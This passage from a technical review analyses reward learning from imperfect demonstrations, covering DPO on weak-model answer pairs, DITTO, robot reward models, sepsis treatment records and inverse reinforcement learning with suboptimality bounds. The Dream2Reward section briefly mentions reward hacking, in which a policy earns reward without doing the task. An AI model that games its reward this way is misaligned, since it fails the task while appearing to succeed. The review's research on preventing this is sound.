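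With the filters, the method slightly improved on its best source. The reward model picked the best of four answers from the top-ranked version, and a model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate the selected answers. This smaller model won 54.3% of its comparisons with Alpaca, versus 48% for the top-ranked version. Without the selection, it won only 40%. The improvement over the source is about ten judgements out of 160, so it could be due to chance.

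In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ranked answers only by the size of the model that wrote them, with no filters. They acknowledge that a smaller model sometimes writes the better answer. They tested the effect of reversing every pair, but did not count how often the smaller model's answer was better. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. Training it to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model raised the average to 64.3, while training on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. The assumed order therefore seems to be right on average, although both differences are small.

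### How two weak models can improve a stronger one

Geng and colleagues also trained strong models on pairs in which both answers came from weaker models. The table compares two ways of using these pairs. Supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning for language models, trains the model to imitate the better answer in each pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on the contrast between the two answers.

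| Model being trained | Before training | Fine-tuning on the better answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

DPO uses the Bradley-Terry formula without a separate reward model. Suppose that training maximises the average reward r minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model π_ref. The penalty is α times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a prompt x, the best policy gives each answer y the probability

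π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/α).

Solving this for the reward gives r = α log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, so DPO can substitute the expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and optimize π directly.

This formula suggests why weak examples can help. As with the noise levels in D-REX, a perfect fit to labels that depend only on the source gives a reward equal to the log of a probability ratio, here between the better source π₁ and the worse source π₂. DPO would then produce

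π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [π₁(y|x)/π₂(y|x)]^(1/α).

Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and α = 1. The student is right 60% of the time, the better teacher 50% and the worse teacher 40%. The ratio of the better teacher's probability to the worse teacher's is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for the right answer and 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 for the wrong one, which multiplies the student's odds of being right by 1.5. The student's accuracy rises from 60% to 69%, although neither teacher was right more than half the time. Imitating the better teacher perfectly would lower it to 50%.

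This works even though many labels are wrong. If the teachers answer independently, only the better teacher is right in 30% of pairs, and only the worse teacher is right in 20%. So 40% of the pairs with exactly one right answer have the wrong label, but in the other 60%, the right answer is ranked higher.

The ratio in D-REX only reflects which actions the clone already favours, whereas the ratio between a larger and a smaller model gives the student new information about how answers change with size. That ratio reflects every such change, whether or not it is an improvement. If the better teacher also used bold headings in 50% of its answers and the worse teacher in 40%, the same calculation would make the student use more headings.

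Geng and colleagues trained a model that averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two. The model then averaged 81.1 per answer, turning almost every word into a heading, because the pairs favored more headings without setting a limit. Training it to imitate the three-heading answers instead reduced the average to 4.4, and training it on the reversed pairs reduced it to 1.1.

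Geng and colleagues prove a related result for logistic regression, in which a student can improve by learning from the difference between two teachers even when learning from either one alone would make it worse. They tested the idea on Tülu 3, an openly documented language model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers had collected answers from models with around 70 billion parameters and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues instead used pairs of answers from a 3-billion-parameter model and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and matched Tülu 3's average on 11 benchmarks. They found that the better answer in each pair can't be much worse than what the student already writes. When that condition is met, the difference in quality between the two answers matters most.

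### Ranking a person above the model's drafts

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced DITTO, a method that teaches a language model to write like a particular person from fewer than ten samples. DITTO briefly fine-tunes the model on the samples, then has it write drafts for the same prompts. These drafts serve as the worse examples, and DITTO uses DPO to train the model to prefer the person's text to them. The updated model then writes new drafts, and the cycle repeats.

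DITTO ranks the person's text first, then the drafts from newest to oldest. In each batch, 70% of the comparisons pair the person's text with the newest drafts, 20% pair it with older drafts, and 10% pair newer drafts with older ones.

The person's writing ranks first by assumption, because DITTO defines the expert as someone whose writing earns the highest possible average reward. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the order of the drafts. Performance was 3.4% lower in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the assumed order was wrong there on average. By the fourth round, performance was 31.5% higher than in the first, but it fell again with more than six rounds.

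Those mistakes probably did little harm, since the comparisons between drafts mattered least. Removing these comparisons lowered DITTO's win rate against other methods from 70.1% to 68.1%, while removing the comparisons between the person's writing and older drafts lowered it to 63.6%.

Shaikh and colleagues also adapt the D-REX condition for extrapolation. Let J be the average reward minus the KL penalty, π* the policy that maximises J, and π̂ the learned policy. Then π̂ beats the demonstrations if

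J(π*) − demonstrations' average reward > α·KL(π̂‖π*) − α·KL(π̂‖π_ref).

The formula for the best policy implies that J(π̂) = J(π*) − α·KL(π̂‖π*). Substituting this into the condition reduces it to the statement that π̂ has a higher average reward than the demonstrations. This is the conclusion itself, so the condition gives no independent reason to expect an improvement. The condition also conflicts with the assumption behind the ranking. If the person's writing has the highest possible average reward, a model can only beat samples that fall below that average.

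The experiments measured imitation rather than extrapolation beyond the demonstrations. For 20 authors, with seven training texts each, GPT-4 judged which of two generated texts sounded more like the author. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons, and supervised fine-tuning won 65%. In a study of email writing, 16 people compared outputs based on their own demonstrations. DITTO won 69% of these comparisons, and fine-tuning won 56%. The drafts helped the model copy a style from very little data.

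### Making a robot fail, or doing without failures

A robot that learns a reward from successful recordings may never see a failure, such as a dropped cup. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes ReWiND, a 2025 robot reward model that learns to predict progress from a few demonstrations and simulates failures by rewinding recordings. For example, a video of a gripper putting a cup on a shelf becomes a video of the gripper taking the cup away.

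Ranking a demonstration above its reversed version is usually correct, because if the original moves towards the goal, the reversed version moves away from it. An exception would be a motion that looks much the same in both directions, such as wiping a table. A reversed success shows the robot steadily undoing its progress, but it doesn't show mistakes such as letting a cup slip from the gripper, because those don't happen in the original.

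Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DenseReward*, make the same objection to methods that reuse successful recordings. They made a simulated robot fail while it picked up and placed objects:

- For a collision, they turned off collision avoidance when planning the robot's path.
- For a missed grasp, they shifted the target so that the gripper closed on air.
- For a drop, they added random rotations while the robot carried the object.
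- For jittery motion, they added a little random noise to the joints at every step.
- For a recovery, they let the robot collide and then planned a new path to the goal.

Each moment of a run has a progress score between 0 and 1. In a failed run, the score rises until the collision, missed grasp or drop, and then decays. A successful but jittery run gets a reduced score, and in a run with a recovery, the score dips before climbing again. A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters learns to predict these scores from camera images and a written instruction. As in SSRR, the training targets are scores rather than rankings.

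Unlike the rankings by model size, this procedure checks every example. A shifted grasp may still succeed by accident, so a run counts as a missed grasp only if the object barely moved. A run counts as a drop only if the robot had first held the object well above the table. These checks confirm that the intended failure happened, but not that the score is right. The designers still decide how much progress a robot has made when it drops a cup halfway.

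The model's average error was 0.081, compared with 0.230 for the best existing robot reward model in the test. The test uses the designers' own scoring rules, which favours a model trained on them. Without any failures in the training data, the error rose to 0.131. The excluded failures included those from two other datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the synthetic ones. Failures, counting jittery and recovered runs, make up about two thirds of the full dataset, so the model trained without them probably also had far less data.

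Fang and colleagues then used the predicted scores as an extra reward for a physical robot arm. The arm stacked cups successfully in eight of ten trials, up from six, and put a ball in a basket in seven of ten, up from four. With so few trials, these gains could be due to chance.

Dream2Reward takes the opposite approach and learns only from successes. From recent images and an instruction, it predicts how the scene should change over the next moments, then compares the prediction with what happened. It represents each change as an arrow in the internal space of an image model. Let a be the cosine of the angle between the predicted and actual arrows, and m the length of the shorter arrow divided by that of the longer one. The reward is

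a·m − 0.3(1 − m), limited to the range from −1 to 1.

A perfect match earns 1. A change in the right direction earns 0.35 if it is half or twice the predicted size. Standing still when the scene should change earns −0.3, and a change of the right size in the opposite direction earns −1.

A network trained by flow matching makes the prediction by learning to transform random noise into the scene that followed in the successful recording. Its loss is the squared error in the direction of that transformation. Neither the loss nor the reward uses a ranking or a failed example.

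Zhang and colleagues report that Dream2Reward separates successes from failures better than rewards based on progress do, and that it reduces reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward without doing the task. A learner can therefore recognise some failures without having seen any. But the method treats departures from the expected change as suspect, even when they are improvements. If every recording of the room with the rug showed the wide detour, the method would probably treat turning into the gap beside the rug as a mistake.

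### Letting patients' outcomes supply the order

Nobody can deliberately worsen a patient's treatment to create training data, but hospital records already contain bad outcomes. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, used them to learn how clinicians try to prevent septic shock, a life-threatening drop in blood pressure caused by infection. The data came from two hospital systems and a public database of intensive-care patients, with equal numbers of patients who did and didn't develop shock.

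The method, CCHAL, pairs every good outcome i with every bad outcome j and maximises

Σ wᵢwⱼ · log σ(Jᵢ − Jⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, J is a patient's weighted return under the learned reward, and the w are weights for each patient's record. This is the Bradley-Terry loss of T-REX with weights. Inside J, decisions count for more if they seem to have contributed to the outcome and are typical of similar patients with the same result.

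The outcomes are real, but a worse outcome doesn't imply worse treatment. Suppose half of all patients receive good care, which lowers the risk of shock from 30% to 20%. If we pair a random patient who avoided shock with one who didn't, and only one of them received good care, there is a 37% chance that it was the patient with shock, in which case the label ranks the poor care higher.

With enough data, errors of this kind can average out, but only if how sick patients are doesn't affect their treatment. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients more aggressively, which can make effective treatment look harmful. CCHAL accounts for a patient's initial risk when it weights decisions, but the loss also pairs low-risk patients who stayed well with high-risk patients who went into shock. The label partly depends on treatment, because one criterion for shock is receiving a drug to raise blood pressure.

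Removing the bad outcomes from reward learning lowered the overlap between predicted and actual clinical decisions. The Jaccard score, which is 1 for perfect overlap, fell from 0.79 to 0.54 on Mayo Clinic data and from 0.89 to 0.78 on the intensive-care data. These drops don't clearly show that contrasting good and bad outcomes helps. On the Mayo data, removing either of CCHAL's other two main components also reduced the score to about 0.55, while an older method with none of the three scored 0.74. The components may depend heavily on one another, or the settings may suit only the complete method.

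The scores also measure agreement with clinicians, not benefit to patients. In one case Islam describes, CCHAL recommended treatment about seven hours before the clinician gave it, but it's impossible to tell from the records whether earlier treatment would have helped.

### Which mistakes the worse examples contain

A reward learned from a contrast can only penalise mistakes that differ between the better and worse examples.

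| Source of the worse examples | Why they should be worse | Mistakes they contain | Mistakes they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | The clone is better than chance | Slips at any moment | Consistent errors |
| Smaller models or weaker prompts | Quality usually rises with size and better prompts | Errors that become rarer in better models | Errors that both models share |
| A model's own drafts | The person sets the standard | Differences from the person's work | The person's own faults |
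| Reversed recordings | The original makes progress | Undoing the task | Drops, collisions and other accidents |
| Scripted failures | The simulator checks each run | Failures that the designers listed | Failures that nobody anticipated |
| Real bad outcomes | The result is on record | Mistakes that people make in practice | Mistakes that didn't affect the outcome |

In the room with the rug, a reversed recording of the wide detour runs from the dock to the door. Unlike the noisy runs in D-REX, it never touches the rug, so training on it can make the learned reward favour the dock but not penalise the rug. A scripted failure would include the rug only if the designer already knew it mattered. Real crossings with known outcomes could reveal a hazard the designer had missed, but a failure caused by a faulty joystick might be wrongly attributed to the route.

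Mistakes that appear on both sides of a comparison are harder to correct. If two language models repeat the same false claim equally often, the ratio between their probabilities is 1, and a perfectly fitted DPO policy leaves the student as likely to make that claim as it was before training. This is safer than imitating either model, but correcting the claim would require another source of information.

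Combining several sources would cover more mistakes than any one of them, but it requires a common scale. Ranking every success above every failure doesn't determine whether a drop is worse than a collision. DenseReward makes such comparisons with scoring curves that its designers chose by hand, which brings back some of the reward design that learning from demonstrations was meant to avoid.

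## Whether the true reward can be recovered from imperfect demonstrations

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses one number for each demonstrator instead of hand-made scores like DenseReward's. The number is an upper bound on how far the demonstrator's average return falls short of the best possible. The researchers prove that, with suitable demonstrators and accurate bounds, a learner can rule out every reward under which the best policy would look clearly bad, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal.

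### From a bound to a set of rewards

The method represents each demonstrator by an occupancy d, which lists the share of time they spend taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying each share by the reward for that state and action, then adding up, gives the demonstrator's average reward, written r · d. The suboptimality of d under a reward r is

S(r, d) = (highest r · d′ that any policy can reach) − r · d.

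A reward r is consistent with demonstrator k only if the demonstrator's suboptimality under r, S(r, dₖ), is at most the declared bound uₖ. (The paper writes ε for the bound, but this report uses ε for the noise level.) Equivalently, r · (d′ − dₖ) ≤ uₖ for every policy d′, and each of these conditions is linear in r. The rewards that meet the conditions for all demonstrators form the feasible reward set. Rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, so suboptimality lies between 0 and 1.

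Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) had already studied such bounds in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but they also needed demonstrations from an optimal expert. In their simplest example, the expert shows that action 1 is at least as good as action 2, and a second person, known to be at most 0.5 worse than the expert, takes action 2. The rewards for the two actions can then differ by at most 0.5, which rules out a quarter of the reward functions that the expert's behaviour allowed.

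In the room with the rug, suppose the learner knows that docking is worth 20 and has to find the penalty p for each step and the extra penalty q for each rug tile. Neither penalty is negative, and the learner considers only the four routes described earlier. One driver takes the wide detour, which has a true return of 8 when the best possible is 10, and declares a bound of 2. The close detour can't be more than 2 points better than the wide one, so p ≤ 1. The straight path can't be more than 2 points better either, so 6p − 3q ≤ 2. Another driver goes straight across the rug, for a true return of 2, and declares a bound of 8. The close detour can't be more than 8 points better than the straight path, so 3q − 4p ≤ 8.

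The true penalties, p = 1 and q = 4, meet all three conditions. So do p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, under which the straight path returns 15.8 and the close detour 15. Under the worst reward that meets the conditions, p = 1/3 and q = 0, the close detour returns 1.33 points less than the straight path. The paper measures recovery by this kind of gap, the largest suboptimality of the truly optimal policy under any reward that meets the conditions.

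### When another demonstrator helps

Each new demonstrator adds conditions, so the feasible set of rewards can shrink but never grow. It shrinks exactly when at least one reward already in the set would make the new demonstrator more suboptimal than their declared bound allows.

The fourteen-step wandering route fails this test. Its true return is 6, so 4 is a valid bound on how far it falls short of the best route. No remaining candidate reward puts it more than 4 points behind, so adding this driver's demonstration rules out no rewards. A bound of 3 would shrink the set of candidates, but it would also remove the true reward.

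The researchers also prove that a new demonstrator shrinks the set if they spend enough time on state-action pairs that nobody has visited. The share of time spent on these new pairs, divided by the number of pairs already visited, must be greater than the new demonstrator's bound. If 100 pairs have been visited and the new demonstrator spends half their time on new ones, the bound must be below 0.005. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, though it shows that visiting new pairs may reveal little when the bound is loose.

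### Two recovery guarantees

One guarantee covers demonstrators who are close to optimal. Let d* be the optimal policy's occupancy. For any demonstrator,

gap ≤ (sum of the absolute differences between d and d*) + u.

Under any surviving reward, the demonstrator is within a bound u of the best policy. No single reward exceeds 1, so moving from d to d* loses at most the sum of the differences between them. If u is 0.05 and that sum is 0.2, the gap to the best policy is at most 0.25. The inequality also holds for weighted averages of demonstrators and their bounds, so the learner benefits from the best combination.

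The other guarantee doesn't need anyone near the optimum. Take a wrong reward r̃, under which the optimal policy is more than δ suboptimal. To remove it, the data must contain a demonstrator k for whom some reward r′ meets these conditions:

- The optimal policy is optimal under r′.
- The optimal policy's lead over demonstrator k is at least as large under r̃ as under r′.
- Under r′, the demonstrator's suboptimality is at most uₖ and no more than δ below it.

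The proof then takes one line:

S(r̃, dₖ) = S(r̃, d*) + (r̃ − r′) · (d* − dₖ) + S(r′, dₖ) > δ + 0 + (uₖ − δ) = uₖ.

A wrong reward is ruled out if it makes a demonstrator look worse than declared. If the data contain such a demonstrator for every wrong reward, the gap is at most δ. Under a slightly stricter version of the condition, a finite number of demonstrators is enough.

The abstract says this guarantee requires "only sufficient coverage", but the last condition also requires bounds accurate to within δ. And poor demonstrators can't always provide that coverage. In the room, an honest bound can remove the reward with p = 1/3 and q = 0 only if it comes from a driver who avoids the rug and takes fewer than twelve steps, which is already better than the wide detour.

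Even a gap of zero doesn't identify the true reward, because a constant reward satisfies every possible bound. The theorems recover the set of rewards under which the truly optimal policy is optimal, possibly tied with many other policies.

### Many bad demonstrators against one good one

The researchers use two small examples to argue that older methods can fail on data for which their own guarantee is strong. The example for maximum-entropy fitting has one state and two actions, of which action 1 is better. One good demonstrator nearly always takes action 1, and many bad ones always take action 2.

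The learner assigns each demonstrator an inverse temperature β based on their declared bound, then finds the reward that makes all the choices most probable. Suppose the good demonstrator has β = 10 and takes action 1 90% of the time, while the bad ones have β = 0.1 and always take action 2. Let Δ be the reward of action 1 minus the reward of action 2. At Δ = 0, the good demonstrator contributes 10 × (0.45 − 0.05) = 4 to the slope of the log-likelihood, and each bad demonstrator contributes −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05. Eighty bad demonstrators therefore cancel out the good one, and with one more, the fitted reward is higher for action 2.

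Lowering β for the bad demonstrators means it takes more of them to distort the fitted reward, but it doesn't remove the problem. The researchers prove that for any fixed positive temperatures, enough bad demonstrators can make the fitted reward favour action 2 by almost the maximum of 1. The proof doesn't directly cover *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, which estimates expertise from the data rather than fixing it.

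Bounds solve this example. The good demonstrator's bound of 0.1 rules out every reward that favours action 2 by more than 0.11, however many other demonstrators disagree, while the bad demonstrators' bound of 1 rules out nothing. But this works because the learner is given information in advance about which demonstrators to trust.

### Correct comparisons, wrong reward

The example for ranking methods has three actions, with rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃. Action 1 is the best and action 3 the worst. A good demonstrator always takes action 1, and a bad one always takes action 3. Two middling demonstrators take action 1 with a small probability ρ and action 2 otherwise.

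The learner receives three correct comparisons: each of the other demonstrators is better than the bad one. The Bradley-Terry log-likelihood is

2 log σ(ρr₁ + (1 − ρ)r₂ − r₃) + log σ(r₁ − r₃),

where σ is the logistic function. The best fit gives action 3 nothing, so we can write r₁ = t and r₂ = 1 − t. As ρ approaches 0, the slope with respect to t becomes

σ(−t) − 2σ(t − 1).

This is −0.04 at t = 0 and −0.73 at t = 1, and negative everywhere in between. The best fit is therefore t = 0, which gives the middling action all the reward and the best action none. The total reward is fixed, so the fit favours action 2, which two comparisons support, over action 1, which only one supports.

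The researchers conclude that the example also applies to D-REX because D-REX uses the same loss. But the example's three comparisons all involve the worst demonstrator, whereas D-REX ranks every pair of runs whose noise levels differ. A full ranking would also place the good demonstrator above each middling one.

The paper doesn't test this case, so this calculation is new. As ρ approaches 0, the two missing comparisons add 2 log σ(2t − 1) to the objective and 4σ(1 − 2t) to its slope. At the correct answer, t = 1, the added slope is 1.076 and the original slope was −0.731, so the total is about +0.34. Since the objective is concave, the slope is also positive for every smaller t, so the best fit is now t = 1, which gives all the reward to the right action.

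The example therefore doesn't support the claim about D-REX. In any case, the demonstrators in the example couldn't be noisy versions of one clone. If the clone always takes action 1, uniform noise makes actions 2 and 3 equally common, so no noise level produces a policy that nearly always takes action 2.

A different example might still lead to the wrong reward. In the robot experiments, D-REX discards pairs whose noise levels differ by less than 0.3. With levels of 0, 0.2 and 0.6, it would drop the comparison between the best two and keep both comparisons with the worst, as in the paper's example. Even when every pair is labelled, very unequal numbers of demonstrators can lead to the wrong reward. With six bad demonstrators instead of one, the same calculation favours action 2 again.

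Both failures depend on the rule that rewards must add up to 1. Without this rule, the T-REX loss on a complete set of correct comparisons approaches zero only if all three actions end up in the right order. The example is still a reason to be careful with incomplete rankings, because correct labels can mislead a learner when they are concentrated on a few options.

### Choosing one reward from the set

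Training a policy requires a single objective, so the learner still has to choose one of the remaining rewards. The paper's method picks the one that creates the largest difference between the demonstrators' average return and that of a much worse baseline policy. If no natural baseline exists, a policy that acts at random can serve as one.

This reintroduces D-REX's assumption that the demonstrators are better than random. According to Brown and colleagues, earlier methods that contrasted demonstrations with random trajectories are special cases of D-REX with one noise level.

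If a random driver in the room needs 40 steps to reach the dock, eight of them on the rug, the difference in average return is 31p + 6.5q, which is largest at p = 1 and q = 4. The method recovers the true reward exactly, but only because the bounds of 2 and 8 equal the amounts by which the two drivers fell short.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose a more cautious rule in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They point out that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and then treat it as the true one. Their rule instead chooses the behaviour whose worst loss over the whole set is smallest. The close detour could be at most 1.33 points short of the best route, compared with 2 for the wide detour, 4 for the wander and 8 for the straight path, so the rule selects the close detour, which neither driver took. It also gives the worst-case loss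 of that choice, which a user can use to decide whether to collect more data.

This calculation is easy with four routes but can be hard in general. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates only how much better one given policy is than another.

### Grid-world and language-model experiments

The method behind the new guarantees was tested on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 one-way portals, some of which shorten the trip to a corner. In one test, the first demonstrator knew about one portal, the second about two, and so on. In the other, each demonstrator knew about a single, different portal. Demonstrators followed the best route that ignored any portals they didn't know about. Each supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps.

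Every demonstrator had the same bound of 0.1, so the bounds didn't indicate which demonstrators knew more. The maximum-entropy baseline used β = 1 for everyone. The table shows how suboptimal the truly optimal policy is under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps. Lower is better.

| Demonstrators' knowledge | Feasible set, 1 demonstrator | Feasible set, 20 demonstrators | Maximum entropy, 1 demonstrator | Maximum entropy, 20 demonstrators |
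|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows from 1 portal to 20 | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One different portal each | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second row is better evidence for learning without an optimal demonstrator, because the last demonstrator in the first row knows every portal. In the second row, the feasible-set method improved fairly steadily, while the baseline barely changed.

However, the measure is lenient. A constant reward would score a perfect 0, although it would teach a policy nothing. The rule for choosing a reward discourages constant ones, but the chosen reward could still score well while leaving many bad policies almost tied with the best one. A stronger test would have been to train a policy on each learned reward and measure its true return. The researchers also left ranking methods out of the results, explaining that these did worse than the other two methods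 and need a strict order of demonstrations.

The language-model experiment used arithmetic questions that each require one to five calls to a set of five tools, such as addition and division. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to score answers, and counted how often it scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool.

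The method was right 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. The maximum-entropy baseline averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing. Four of the five demonstrators wrote "unknown" at every step, so a method that fits the most common behaviour could easily learn to favour that answer. It is less clear why the baseline would favour a wrong arithmetic tool, since no demonstrator ever called one.

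The new method probably benefited a great deal from the choice of baseline answers, which replaced every tool with "unknown" and so differed from the demonstrations only where a demonstrator had named the correct tool. Maximum-entropy fitting didn't receive these answers, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the bounds from the benefit of using deliberately worsened examples.

### Who could declare a bound

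The bounds are the method's hardest input to supply, because someone who knows that the wide detour falls exactly 2 points short already knows a lot about the reward. Poiani and colleagues suggest three formulas for calculating a bound without that knowledge. All three assume rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, so no return exceeds 1/(1 − γ).

If the demonstrator behaves optimally for slightly different dynamics, such as a more sensitive joystick, the bound is 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest difference in the transition probabilities. At γ = 0.99, this exceeds the maximum return of 100 once the difference is above about 0.005. If the demonstrator plans with a different discount factor γ′, the bound is 2|γ − γ′|/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ′)]. Planning with 0.98 instead of 0.99 gives a bound of 100, which equals the maximum return and so also rules nothing out.

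The remaining formula applies when the absolute differences between a demonstrator's action probabilities and the optimal ones add up to at most x in every state. Poiani and colleagues bound the demonstrator's loss in return by x/(1 − γ), which seems to be missing a square in the denominator. Suppose that γ = 0.99, and that staying in one state earns 1 per step forever, while leaving it earns nothing from then on. The optimal policy always stays and has a return of 100. A policy that leaves with probability 0.05 at each step has x = 0.1, so it should lose at most 10, but its return is only about 16. Dividing by (1 − γ)² instead gives a valid bound of 1,000, which is useless here because no policy can lose more than 100.

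Loose bounds are safe but uninformative. A bound that is too tight can rule out the true reward, and the learner may get no warning, because a constant reward still satisfies every condition. Suppose the driver on the wide detour wrongly claims to be perfect and declares a bound of 0. The step penalty p must then be 0, and the rule for choosing a reward gives q = 8/3. The close detour, the wide detour and the wander all tie. If the driver on the rug makes the same mistake instead, the rule gives p = 1 and q = 4/3, and crossing the rug looks as good as the close detour.

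When the bounds are unknown, the researchers recommend starting with loose values and tightening them while monitoring validation performance and violations of the conditions. Validation performance is needed to detect a bound that is too tight, since violations alone can't show this, but measuring it requires some independent knowledge of the goal.

### Bounds, orders and noise levels

Lazzati and Metelli treat each kind of feedback as the set of rewards it allows, which makes different kinds easy to compare. The last row of the table applies their treatment of a preference between two policies to injected noise.

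| What the learner knows | Example in the room | Condition on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on suboptimality | The wide detour is at most 2 points short | 2p ≤ 2 and 6p − 3q ≤ 2 |
| Order of two trajectories | The wide detour beats the rug route | 3q − 6p ≥ 0 |
| Exact Bradley-Terry probability, β = 1 | A judge prefers the wide detour 99.75% of the time | 3q − 6p ≈ 6 |
| Order of two noise levels | The clone is better at ε = 0.05 than at ε = 0.2 | Average return is at least as high at ε = 0.05 |

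Upper bounds don't determine which driver is better. The drivers' bounds of 2 and 8 allow p = 1/3 and q = 0, and under those values the driver on the rug is better. Adding the comparison in the second row removes every remaining reward under which the rug route is better than the close detour, and the gap falls from 1.33 to 0. Because the penalties can't be negative, that comparison alone makes the close detour at least as good as any other route, even without the bounds. The bounds add information about the size of the penalties, which matters when a route sometimes goes wrong by chance.

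The paper also combines the two kinds of information in an extension where one demonstrator is known to beat another by at least a stated margin. Any positive margin rules out the constant reward, and the margins along a chain of demonstrators add up to a minimum difference between the best and worst policies.

A noise level is the easiest of these inputs to obtain, since the learner sets it. The condition in the table applies only to average returns, whereas D-REX labels individual runs. Neither gives an upper bound on how far the clone falls short of the best policy, because adding noise only compares the clone with worse versions of itself.
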